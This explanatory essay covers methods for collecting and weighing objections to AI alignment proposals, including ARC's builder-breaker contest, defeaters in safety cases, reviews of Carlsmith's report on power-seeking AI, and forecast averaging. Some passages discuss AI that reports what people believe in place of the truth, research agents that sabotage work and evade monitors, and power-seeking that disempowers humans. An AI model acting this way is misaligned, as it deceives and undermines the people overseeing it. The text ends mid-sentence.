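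A "builder" proposes a way to train an AI to tell people the truth. A "breaker" replies with a counterexample, a plausible story in which that training instead produces an AI that reports whatever people would believe. The builder then has to change the method or abandon it. Each objection is therefore tied to one version of one proposal, and the record shows which change was meant to answer it.

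ARC opened the builder's role to the public in a contest in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. None of the proposals solved the problem. In its account of the results, ARC grouped the proposals by their main idea and gave counterexamples to each idea, so that a single objection could apply to many proposals.

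In the game, a breaker only has to describe a plausible way for a method to fail, even if it is unlikely. ARC chose this standard because it wanted methods that would work even in the worst case. But someone deciding whether to fund or use a method with ten counterexamples still has to estimate how likely each one is.

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play both roles in a similar game about definitions. One copy of a model attacked a definition of a word such as "friend" or "game", another repaired it, and they repeated this. For "a game is an activity done for fun", a model offered the case of a stressed professional poker player. Everyone accepted that poker is still a game when a player isn't enjoying it.

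Many later attacks were much worse. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 60 counterexamples, which it and five people (the two authors and three philosophy graduate students) then judged. The people accepted 32% on average and Opus accepted 60%. Opus was more lenient in 96 of the 108 cases where it disagreed with a person. For example, it accepted that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game that the definition wrongly left out, but four of the five people rejected this. The people often disagreed with each other too, so their majority view isn't fully reliable, but that doesn't explain why Opus accepted nearly twice as many.

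In chains of 50 rounds that mixed models from three companies, the rated accuracy of the definitions stopped improving after the second round. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95, largely by adding exceptions, while the share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. A safety proposal that goes through many rounds of AI criticism could similarly accumulate long answers to objections that were never valid. Newer models may be better critics, but a person should still check an AI-written objection before anyone changes a plan because of it.

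### A journal that publishes its reviewers' doubts

Journals normally don't publish reviewers' criticisms of the papers they accept. Alignment, a planned journal for AI alignment research, intends to publish a "reviewer abstract" beside each accepted paper, in which one reviewer describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and assumptions. It also plans to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper.

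Its founders tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 for an excellent one and $100 for writing the abstract, which came to about $850 per paper. Authors and reviewers had very few arguments over the wording, although the founders had feared them. First reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. It's hard to attribute the promptness to the payments, because reviewers also had the conference deadline to meet.

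The abstracts contain real objections. One comes from Rif Saurous, who reviewed a paper presenting a mathematical model of how AI systems acquire general abilities as they grow. Saurous points out that nothing in the model learns, and that the paper leaves unclear why general abilities should appear suddenly above a certain size. Reviewers were instructed to describe deficiencies in this way, not merely call something weak.

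Reviewer abstracts are an incomplete record of objections. A single reviewer writes each one and may leave out what the others saw. More seriously, only accepted papers get them. When a paper fails because of a fatal objection, the public learns of the objection only if the authors release the discussion or a reviewer posts the criticism. Otherwise, a later team could propose the same plan without knowing why it failed.

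The same project has looked at AI tools that could improve the reviews themselves. At the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, an AI agent read more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested changes where a comment was vague or the paper had already answered it. The Alignment journal reports that 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and that people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Clearer objections are easier to split and merge, so a tool like this may be more useful to the person compiling the list than an AI that adds objections.

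### Estimating what everyone missed

A list of objections contains only the flaws somebody noticed. The overlap between independent reviewers' lists gives a rough idea of how many flaws they all missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

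Suppose Ana finds 8 flaws in a proposal, Ben finds 6, and 4 of these are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's flaws. If he was equally likely to notice the flaws she found and the flaws she missed, he found about half of all the flaws there are. Since he found 6, the total is about 12:

total ≈ (Ana's flaws × Ben's flaws) / shared flaws = 8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

The two lists together contain 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different flaws, so about 2 remain undiscovered. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 11.6, and any total from 10 to about 15 would fit the evidence reasonably well.

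Mistakes in compiling the list change the estimate. If the person merging the lists overlooks one of the four matches, the estimate rises from 12 to 16. Invalid objections also raise it. Suppose Ana asks an AI model for help and adds four plausible but invalid objections, none of which Ben raises. Her list grows to 12, and the estimate becomes 12 × 6 / 4 = 18. Given how many invalid counterexamples Opus accepted, somebody should remove the invalid objections before calculating the estimate.

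The reviewers must also work separately. Commenters on a public forum have little reason to repeat a point someone has already made, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The Alignment journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own. This rule is meant to stop the AI report from steering them, but it would also keep their first reports usable for this calculation.

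Two reviewers are often too few. In the earlier example of a manuscript with eight planted weaknesses, two reviewers who each find two have a 54% chance of sharing none, and the formula then gives no answer because it divides by zero. They have a 43% chance of sharing one, which gives an estimate of 4, and a 4% chance of sharing both, which gives an estimate of 2. The formula can never give the correct total of 8 in this example.

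### How many reviewers it takes

If each reviewer has probability p of noticing a flaw, independently of the others, all n reviewers miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The share of flaws that at least one of them finds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer fitted a curve of this kind in 1993 to eleven studies in which people looked for problems in software interfaces. Nielsen later gave the average p as 31%, which is the source of the well-known advice that five test users will find about 85% of the problems.

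Medical journals have measured p for reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts. The manuscript with eight weaknesses comes from a 1998 experiment in which Fiona Godlee and colleagues altered a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found an average of two weaknesses, or 25%. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking them to sign their reports, made no real difference. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers papers that each contained nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, or 29%, and short training courses improved this only slightly.

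The first three rows below use these rates in the formula. The last row is a hypothetical case in which p again averages 25%, but half the flaws are easy to see (p = 45%) and half are hard to see (p = 5%).

| Source of p | 1 reviewer | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues (25%) | 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% |
| Schroter and colleagues (29%) | 29% | 64% | 82% | 97% |
| Nielsen and Landauer (31%) | 31% | 67% | 84% | 98% |
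| Hypothetical mixture (45% and 5%) | 25% | 49% | 59% | 70% |

A laboratory that asks three people to review a safety plan should therefore expect them to miss a third or more of its flaws, even if they are as good as the reviewers in these studies.

The last row is probably the most realistic, because some errors are much easier to see than others. In Schroter's study, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that the randomisation was biased, which is about twice the average rate for all errors. Once reviewers have found the easy flaws, additional reviewers mostly find the same ones again.

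The rates may not carry over to alignment proposals. Medical reviewers learn to look for well-known errors such as biased randomisation. Alignment has few checklists of such errors, and the important flaws often lie in an assumption about systems that nobody has built, so p is probably lower for those flaws.

### Flaws that nobody is placed to see

The overlap calculation also underestimates the total when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a plan has 10 easy flaws that each reviewer finds with probability 70% and 10 hard ones that each finds with probability 10%. Two reviewers working separately will each find 8 flaws on average. About 5 of these will be the same, nearly all of them easy, so the estimate is 8 × 8 / 5, or about 13, when the true number is 20.

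A shared blind spot is worse. Suppose that besides the 12 flaws Ana and Ben could have noticed, the plan has 8 more that neither could see, because both learned from the same people to take an assumption for granted. Their lists are the same as before, so the estimate is still 12, but the true number is again 20. A third reviewer with the same background won't help, because that person will mostly repeat what is already listed, and the high overlap will make the list look nearly complete. Copies of one AI model are likely to have a severe form of this problem, for the reason given in O2.

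One remedy is to use reviewers with different backgrounds, and people and AI models seem to notice different things. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside the human ones. In a follow-up survey described by the Alignment journal, 46.6% of reviewers said the AI had caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed things that people would catch. It was better at finding technical errors and weaker at judging whether a paper was new or important. These are opinions, not counts of verified flaws, but they suggest that adding one AI reviewer to a human panel helps more than then adding a second copy of the same AI.

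The estimate is too high when reviewers look for very different things. If one reviewer examines only the mathematics of a plan and finds 8 flaws, and another examines only its assumptions about how companies will behave and finds 6, they may have just one flaw in common, and the formula then gives a total of 48. When reviewers divide a plan this way, it's better to have at least two for each part and estimate the parts separately.

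The calculation also counts every flaw equally, so an estimate of two undiscovered flaws could mean two spelling mistakes or include a fatal flaw. Somebody could repeat the calculation using only the objections with a high product of centrality and strength, but most proposals would have too few of those for the overlap to be informative.

Planting flaws in alignment proposals would measure reviewers' detection rates without relying on overlap between their objections. If reviewers found three of ten planted flaws, a funder would know roughly how much to trust them when they report no flaws of that kind. But the experimenter can only plant kinds of flaw that somebody already knows about, so reviewers could find every planted flaw and still miss a kind that the experimenter also missed.

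## Fitting objections to the steps of an argument

Whoever combines the objections has to lay out the proposal's argument and work out which step each objection affects, because even a complete list of objections does not show whether the proposal still works. One correct objection can defeat a plan if everything else depends on the step it concerns, while five may do little harm if the plan can reach the same result another way.

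### Splitting a claim into parts

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have long had this problem. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains Assurance 2.0, one of their more rigorous methods for handling it. A developer begins with a top claim, such as "this system is safe to release", splits it into sub-claims that together establish it, and keeps splitting until each of the lowest claims rests on evidence or a stated assumption. Every split also needs a side-claim explaining why the sub-claims are enough. For example, when a developer argues hazard by hazard, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete.

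*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks. One claim is that the company would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline. Three sub-claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within one day after that. The side-claim is that each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. If staff have to wait two days for a manager's approval, the company may miss the deadline even if all three sub-claims are true.

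An objection becomes a defeater when a reviewer attaches it to a particular part of this structure. Barrett and colleagues attach one to the monitoring evidence, because attackers try to stay hidden and sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices. Another defeater concerns the shutdown. The company has successfully tested its emergency procedure, but people may not follow it under pressure. This is an objection to the side-claim that the test was like a real emergency, not to the test results.

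Placing an objection this precisely helps the proposer answer it. Suppose the plan to automate alignment research includes the claim that human reviewers will catch bad work, and the evidence is a trial in which they found most of the errors planted in papers. A critic could cite another trial with the opposite result (a rebutting defeater), point out that the organisers left out the hardest papers (an undermining defeater), or argue that planted errors are easier to find than the errors an AI would make (an undercutting defeater). Repeating the trial with the hardest papers included would answer the second objection but not the third.

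### What happens to a defeater

A defeater can start out as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", an example from *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024). Even a defeater this vague immediately makes the claim it concerns unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that one, including the top claim. One reviewer can therefore hold up the whole case until somebody investigates.

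Sustaining a defeater means showing that the doubt is correct. The developers must then change the argument, and possibly the system as well. Until they do, the claim usually counts as unsupported rather than false, because evidence that the monitoring might miss attacks is not evidence that it will. The claim counts as false only if the defeater is its exact opposite.

Refuting a defeater means showing that the doubt is mistaken, often by attacking a step in the reasoning behind it. The original claim then regains whatever support it had.

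The developers can also accept a defeater as a residual risk, but they have to show that the risk is small enough to tolerate. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to keep count of these risks because small ones can add up. They say that ten minor doubts of the same kind might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the process with a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. A critic objects that these might work today and fail next week. The electrician can partly answer this by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but the switch or the wiring could still fail, so the objection stands. The electrician should therefore revise the top claim to specify how long the light must keep working, and supply evidence for that. This improves the case even though the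 critic hasn't shown that anything is wrong with the light.

Developers can keep refuted defeaters in the file as commentary, so that later reviewers with the same doubt can find the answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with its rationale, its possible impact and the assumptions behind the assessment. The assumptions matter most when developers dismiss a doubt. If a laboratory rules out sabotage because its model can't run code unattended, somebody should reopen the question when the next model can.

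*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure of progress that reports the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, such as 9 out of 10. This count doesn't show how much confidence should rise with each resolved defeater, and the one left unresolved could be enough to defeat the argument. A team that barely looked for problems might also score 3 out of 3.

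Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. The answer probably depends on whether the original estimate already allowed for the doubt. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that a plan works, and that estimate includes a 5% chance of a particular fatal flaw. Ruling out the flaw raises the developer's confidence to 0.80 / 0.95, or 84%. If nobody had thought of the flaw before a reviewer raised it, refuting it mostly brings the developer back to 80%.

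Time is short in AI development, so Barrett and colleagues also suggest an order for investigating defeaters. They would start with those that are likely to be correct, would badly damage the argument and are easy to check. (They took their own probabilities from a simulated panel of language models.) Starting there would often lead a team to find serious problems early, which saves work if the plan has to change.

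### When objections attack each other

Critics may reject the proposer's answer to their objection, and the proposer may then reject their reply. Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) provides a general way to work out which arguments survive such an exchange, using only a list of the arguments and a record of which ones attack which. An argument survives if nothing attacks it, or if surviving arguments defeat all its attackers.

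Take these three arguments about automated alignment research:

- A: Human reviewers can catch bad research.
- B: Human reviewers approve anything that looks professional.
- C: In a trial, reviewers rejected most papers that looked professional but were wrong.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C survives and B falls. B was the only argument against A, so A survives too. A critic then adds D, the objection that the papers in the trial had unusually obvious mistakes. D attacks C, and nothing attacks D, so D survives and C falls. B therefore survives, and A falls.

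Some arguments attack each other. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, gives the example of wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the explanations are rivals, there are two acceptable positions, one for each. Adding the argument that it is cloudy, and so the sprinkler is off, leaves rain as the only acceptable explanation.

Two objections to a safety plan can contradict each other and still both count against it. For example, one expert might reject automated alignment research because AI able to do it will arrive too late to help, while another rejects it because such AI will arrive very soon, before anyone knows how to check its work. They can't both be right, but the plan fails in both of the acceptable positions, so a decision-maker could reject it without settling which expert is correct. But the AI might arrive between the two dates, perhaps at just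 the right time for the plan to work. Dung's method accounts for this possibility only if someone adds it as a third argument that attacks the other two.

The method's results depend heavily on what people enter, because it treats every attack as equally strong. A weak reply that nobody answers can therefore rescue a bad plan, and on a busy forum the more patient side would tend to win. Assurance 2.0 partly protects against this by requiring a refutation to have its own supporting argument before it counts. Bloomfield and colleagues also use their rules more modestly, to find the parts of a case that are still in dispute, and leave people to judge who is right.

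### How small doubts add up

A safety case can have no open defeaters and still leave some doubt about every step. Assurance 2.0 has two rules for working out how those doubts affect the top claim.

The product rule multiplies the confidence in each component. If a claim depends on components with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and they are independent,

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the rule can also work when the components are related. Developers usually assess each part on the assumption that the rest of the case is true, so the probabilities they assign are already conditional on one another and can be multiplied. The argument is sound if people assess the parts this way, though they may find it hard.

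The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the chances that each component is wrong:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

This is a lower bound, and it holds however the components are related. The doubts add up exactly only if no two components can fail together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that independence is enough, but with independent components, the sum counts some failures twice and makes the case look slightly worse than it is.

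Barrett and colleagues' seven-day shutdown claim rests on seven components: three pieces of evidence and four side-claims. With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, plus some doubt about the side-claims, the product rule gives the claim a probability of about 20%. The doubts add up to more than 100%, so the lower bound on that probability is zero. For the claim to reach 95% with seven equally probable components, each would need a probability of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve for claims about how a company or an attacker will behave, and the seven components are only a small part of a full safety case.

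The first two columns of results below apply these rules to seven equal components. The last column is for a plan with two independent routes to the same claim. Each route has seven components of its own, and either is enough to establish the claim.

| Confidence in each component | Product rule | Sum-of-doubts bound | Two independent routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% | 73% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 91% |
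| 99% | 93% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.8% |

A developer can tolerate more doubt about each component by adding a second route to the same conclusion. For instance, a laboratory might argue that its research agents have no wish to sabotage their work, and separately that monitors would catch them if they tried. With the second route, each component needs about 96.4% confidence to reach 95% overall, which allows five times as much doubt about each one.

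The benefit shrinks quickly if the routes share a weakness. If there is a 5% chance that one mistake would invalidate both routes, overall confidence cannot exceed 95%. O2 describes how this could happen in automated alignment research. The same agents might produce the evidence that they are honest and the evidence that the monitors work, and make the same error in both.

Bloomfield and colleagues are wary of joining alternative arguments with a simple "or". Once a developer has established one argument, the claim counts as proved and nobody needs to finish the other, which defeats the purpose of having two. Similarly, if either of two systems can keep a plant safe, the developer still has to consider whether they might interfere with each other when both are working.

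Both rules can give misleading results. A developer who splits a step into several smaller ones adds numbers to multiply, so the more thorough case can look worse. Deleting a whole branch of evidence raises the result, unless somebody notices that the argument no longer works without it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say the absolute values mean little and recommend using the results to compare versions of a case or to find its weak parts. Practitioners seem even more doubtful. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view.

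### Voting on the premises

So far, this section has assumed that somebody investigates each objection and decides whether it is correct. A panel that can't investigate may vote instead, which causes a different problem when an argument has several steps. Suppose the plan to automate alignment research will work only if people can judge the research, somebody catches the errors the agents share, and the agents don't sabotage anything. Three reviewers each doubt a different premise.

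| Reviewer | People can judge the research | Somebody catches shared errors | The agents don't sabotage | The plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dev | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Emma | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel accepts every premise by two votes to one. If it then draws the conclusion from those premises, it approves a plan that all three members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this kind of conflict the discursive dilemma.

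A panel might reasonably want its voting rule to work for any consistent opinions its members may have, to count every member equally, and to settle each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule with all of these features can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers when the questions are logically connected like the ones above.

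With premise-by-premise voting, the panel votes only on the premises and accepts whatever conclusion follows from the results. With conclusion-only voting, it decides whether the plan works without agreeing on the reasons. The choice affects how often the panel is wrong. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has an 80% chance of being right about each premise.

| | Premise-by-premise | Conclusion-only |
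|---|---|---|
| Approves a plan whose three premises are all true | 72% | 52% |
| Approves a plan with one false premise | 8.3% | 4.5% |

Reviewers are much better at recognising a good plan when they vote on each premise than when they vote only on the conclusion, because they can correct each other's mistakes along the way. But they also approve a flawed plan nearly twice as often. If half the plans are good and half have one false premise, voting only on the conclusion is better when wrongly approving a plan is more than about five times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. A funder choosing small experiments would probably do better with votes on the premises, while a laboratory deciding whether to trust an AI with its own safety research might prefer a vote on the conclusion.

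Both kinds of vote can override a fatal objection, because the one reviewer who noticed it may lose two to one. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, Carla, Dev and Emma would each attach their objection as a defeater, and the plan would remain unsupported until somebody had dealt with all three. This is slower, but the outcome depends on whether the objections are correct rather than how many people raised them.

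### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith's earlier report on power-seeking AI has had unusually detailed public reviews. The report argues that the risk is serious, whereas a safety case argues that a system is safe, so a reviewer who rejects one of the report's premises is being optimistic. According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, then Carlsmith's employer, asked a range of people to review a draft. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to get reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with exceptionally good records at predicting events.

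The report divides the risk into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, people can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build such AI without unwanted power-seeking than to build a flawed version that looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
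| High-impact failures: some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: the problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 1% |

The table shows where the disagreement is. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, with probabilities that multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. Their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They differ most over disempowerment, so an argument about how difficult alignment is would have missed the main disagreement. Carlsmith regards the final premise as largely a question of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the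 product of all six of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5% without changing any of their predictions about events.

The forecasters' overall answer was five times the product of their probabilities for the premises, which can happen even if every forecaster is consistent. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others added forecasts. After a final round of updates in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers to each question separately. The product of the medians for the premises can differ from the median overall answer. For example, suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 10%. Each premise's median is 10%, so the product is 1%. The forecasters' own overall answers are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

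The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2200, but that forecast assumed AGI arrives by 2070. They gave that assumption a 40% chance, so the chance of both is about 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4%. The extra 130 years and the broader description of the catastrophe could easily explain the remaining gap between 2.4% and 1%. Quoting 1% and 6% side by side makes the group look much less consistent than it was.

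The 12 earlier reviewers in Carlsmith's public table disagreed far more, with overall answers ranging from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Nine of them gave a number for every premise. Their median answers for the six premises were 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%, but their median overall answer was only 3.5%, a mismatch like the discursive dilemma. Four of the nine gave at least one premise 20% or less, but they did not all doubt the same one, so the medians don't reflect much of their doubt.

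The written objections show this more clearly. The table gives the lowest premise for each of four sceptical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Lowest premise | Main reason | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Timelines, 10% | Such AI will take longer to build | 2% |
| Garfinkel | Alignment difficulty, 15% | Selecting AI that doesn't seek power may be easy in practice | 0.4% |
| Anonymous software engineer | High-impact failures, 10% | Early warnings and feedback will prevent large failures | 2% |
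| Aschenbrenner | Disempowerment, 20% | People can correct most failures, with help from other AI | 0.5% |

On the midpoint reading, the true risk would be between 0.4% and 2%. On the combination reading, each of the four is right about the premise they doubted most and Carlsmith is right about the other two, so the risk would be about 0.02%, far below what any of the four believed. Similarly, if several critics of a safety plan are each right about a different necessary step, the plan's chances of success can be lower than even the most pessimistic of them thought.

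### Whether the steps themselves bias the answer

Soares objected to the structure of the argument as well as to its numbers. He and several other reviewers worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, in which somebody makes a likely event look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. People are often reluctant to give very high probabilities. If all six steps deserve 95%, the product is 74%, but a reviewer who cautiously gives each step 80% will get 26%.

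Reviewers may also forget that each premise assumes the earlier ones. Suppose two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, and are either both true or both false. The chance that both are true is 50%, but someone who doesn't update on the first will multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%. In Carlsmith's argument, if people have failed to solve alignment, they may also respond badly to early failures, so the later premises should be more likely than they look in isolation.

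Soares cut the argument down to three larger steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He also thought it more natural to ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. Asking this can change the estimate, because many people would find it just as hard to give 95% to each step in an argument for survival, which would make survival look unlikely.

The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar complaint. He thought the premises led people to ask whether a particular AI system would take power, when they should have asked whether humanity could reach a state in which nobody would deploy such a system. The number of developers matters because, if each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Lifland proposed thinking about "win conditions", as players of strategy games do, and estimating the chance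 of reaching a stable and safe position.

Carlsmith replied that this was too broad for his report, because an estimate of the chance that the future goes well would have to cover deliberate misuse of AI, disappointing but survivable outcomes, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that humanity needs to reach a state in which no one deploys AI that disempowers people, and said the report could have emphasised this more. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but still thought people needed to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

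Carlsmith's six premises set out a well-defined question, and a vaguer one would have made the reviews harder to compare. But the premises describe only one route to catastrophe. The probabilities Lifland gave his own premises multiplied to 30%, but he put the chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. He thought, for example, that people might deploy dangerous systems that don't look attractive to deploy, a possibility the premises leave out.

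It is harder to tell how much the multiple-stage fallacy affected the reviewers' numbers. The superforecasters' survey included a question on whether their direct estimates differed from the product of their premise probabilities. The gap between 1% and 0.2% fits the complaint, but taking medians can produce such a gap on its own. Comparing each person's answers avoids this problem. Of the nine reviewers who gave all six numbers, eight had overall answers that roughly matched their products, so they probably just multiplied. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, whose premise probabilities multiply to 44% but who answered 65%. He was among those worried about the fallacy, but he also thought people should give some weight to the views of pessimists, which could explain part of the difference.

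A direct estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because people can also overestimate how likely a detailed story is. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an experiment about Linda, an outspoken woman who had campaigned on social issues as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more charitable explanation, that people were judging how well the description supported each statement. On either explanation, a vivid account of an AI takeover could lead people to overestimate its probability when they don't work through the steps.

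If a developer multiplies overly low probabilities through a safety case, the system will look less safe than it is, which mainly causes delay and extra work. If a reviewer does the same with a risk argument, the danger will look smaller than it is. Lifland suggested making both kinds of estimate and reconciling them. For a safety plan, this means asking the same reviewers for the steps by which it could succeed and the steps by which it could fail. If the two calculations give 20% for success and 20% for failure, the reviewers must have left out some routes or given some steps too low a probability, because the total is 60% short.

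## Averaging reviewers' estimates

Once each reviewer has settled on an estimate, most panels average the estimates. The average always lies between the lowest estimate and the highest, so anyone who relies on it is acting on a value somewhere in the middle. It is easiest to see when averaging works by starting with a question that has a known answer.

### When errors cancel

Suppose the right answer is 60. One reviewer says 40 and another says 70, so their errors are 20 and 10. Their average, 55, is off by only 5 because one estimate was too low and the other too high, so the errors partly cancelled. If the reviewers instead say 70 and 90, their errors are 10 and 30, and their average, 80, is off by 20. That is the same as the average of their two errors, and worse than the first reviewer's error.

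Larrick and Soll (2006) point out in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* that averaging must beat the typical judge whenever the estimates bracket the truth, as 40 and 70 do here. In their experiments, many people wrongly thought that the average of two judges' estimates would be only as accurate as the average judge. Somebody who believes this has little reason to combine opinions and may look for the best expert instead. The mistake was less common when the estimates bracketed the truth more often. Minson et al. (2011) note that pairs of people gain much more from consistent averaging when their first estimates bracket the answer.

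For squared errors there is an exact relationship:

(error of the average)² = average of the squared errors − variance of the estimates.

If the true value is 60 and two reviewers estimate 40 and 70, their squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250. Each estimate is 15 away from their mean of 55, so the variance is 225. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error gives 25, the squared error of the mean. With estimates of 70 and 90, the same calculation gives 500 − 100 = 400, so the mean is off by 20. The squared error of the mean is never larger than the reviewers' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. But a wild guess raises the average squared error as well as the variance, so this is no reason to invite reviewers with wild opinions.

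Probabilities are a harder case. An alignment plan either works or fails, so every estimate between 0% and 100% lies on the same side of the outcome. Estimates of 10% and 70% are both too low if the plan works and both too high if it fails. Averaging them still improves the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability (lower is better). If the plan works, the two estimates score 0.45 on average, and their mean of 40% scores 0.36. If the plan fails, the figures are 0.25 and 0.16. The improvement is 0.09 either way, so averaging is a sensible precaution when nobody knows which reviewer to trust, but the improvement is not evidence that 40% is the right figure.

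The midpoint reading applies to a single plan only if there is a correct probability for the reviewers' estimates to fall on either side of. The usual assumption is that an ideal forecaster would give this "true" probability and each real forecaster reports it with random error. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, find this implausible because it treats forecasters as all applying the same procedures to the same data and differing only through many small mistakes. Some reviewers do disagree because of small mistakes in a shared calculation, but Yudkowsky and Clymer's disagreement about automated alignment research did not arise that way.

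### Mean, median and log odds

A panel can combine probabilities by taking their mean or median, but forecasters also often average the log odds. They convert each probability p into ln(p / (1 − p)), average the results, and convert that average back into a probability. The table compares the three methods for a panel of five. Four reviewers give a plan 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and the fifth reviewer's estimate varies.

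| Fifth reviewer | Mean | Median | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 44% | 50% | 35% |
| 0.01% | 44% | 50% | 16% |

The median stays at 50% however pessimistic the fifth reviewer is. That is useful if she misread the plan, but dangerous if she found a fatal objection. The mean falls a little, but is almost the same whether her estimate is 2% or 0.01%. The average of log odds changes a great deal between those two estimates, because the odds at 0.01% are about 200 times smaller than at 2%.

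The sensitivity of averaged log odds to very small estimates makes sense when a forecaster has good grounds for such a small number. But few people can tell a 2% chance from a 0.01% chance for, say, automated alignment research, so this method may give the most influence to whoever is least careful with small numbers. A single reviewer who answers 0% would bring the panel's estimate to 0%. When overall estimates differ as much as they do in the reviews of Carlsmith's report, the choice of averaging method could affect the result more than most of the individual estimates do.

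A reviewer who misread the proposal and one who found a fatal objection to it can give the same low estimate. The organiser can't distinguish the two by applying a formula to the estimates, and has to read the outlying reviewer's reasons.

### When agreement should raise confidence

Suppose people start out giving a plan a 50% chance of working, and three reviewers then each arrive at 70% from different evidence. One ran an experiment, another examined the theory, and the third looked at how a company would carry the plan out. The mean, the median and the average of log odds are all 70%. But someone who had all three pieces of evidence should be much more confident than that. A 70% chance is the same as odds of 7 to 3, so each reviewer's evidence multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 7/3:

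7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 12.7, or a probability of about 93%.

This calculation requires the three pieces of evidence to be independent, meaning that nothing connects them except whether the plan works. Forecasters call it extremizing when they move a pooled estimate outwards like this. Jonathan Baron and colleagues defended the practice in 2014 with a similar case, in which every forecaster says 60% but each has different information.

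Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain why a plain average tends to be too timid. Each forecast already includes the starting probability that everybody shared, so the average keeps pulling towards it when it should count only once. In terms of odds, the correction is

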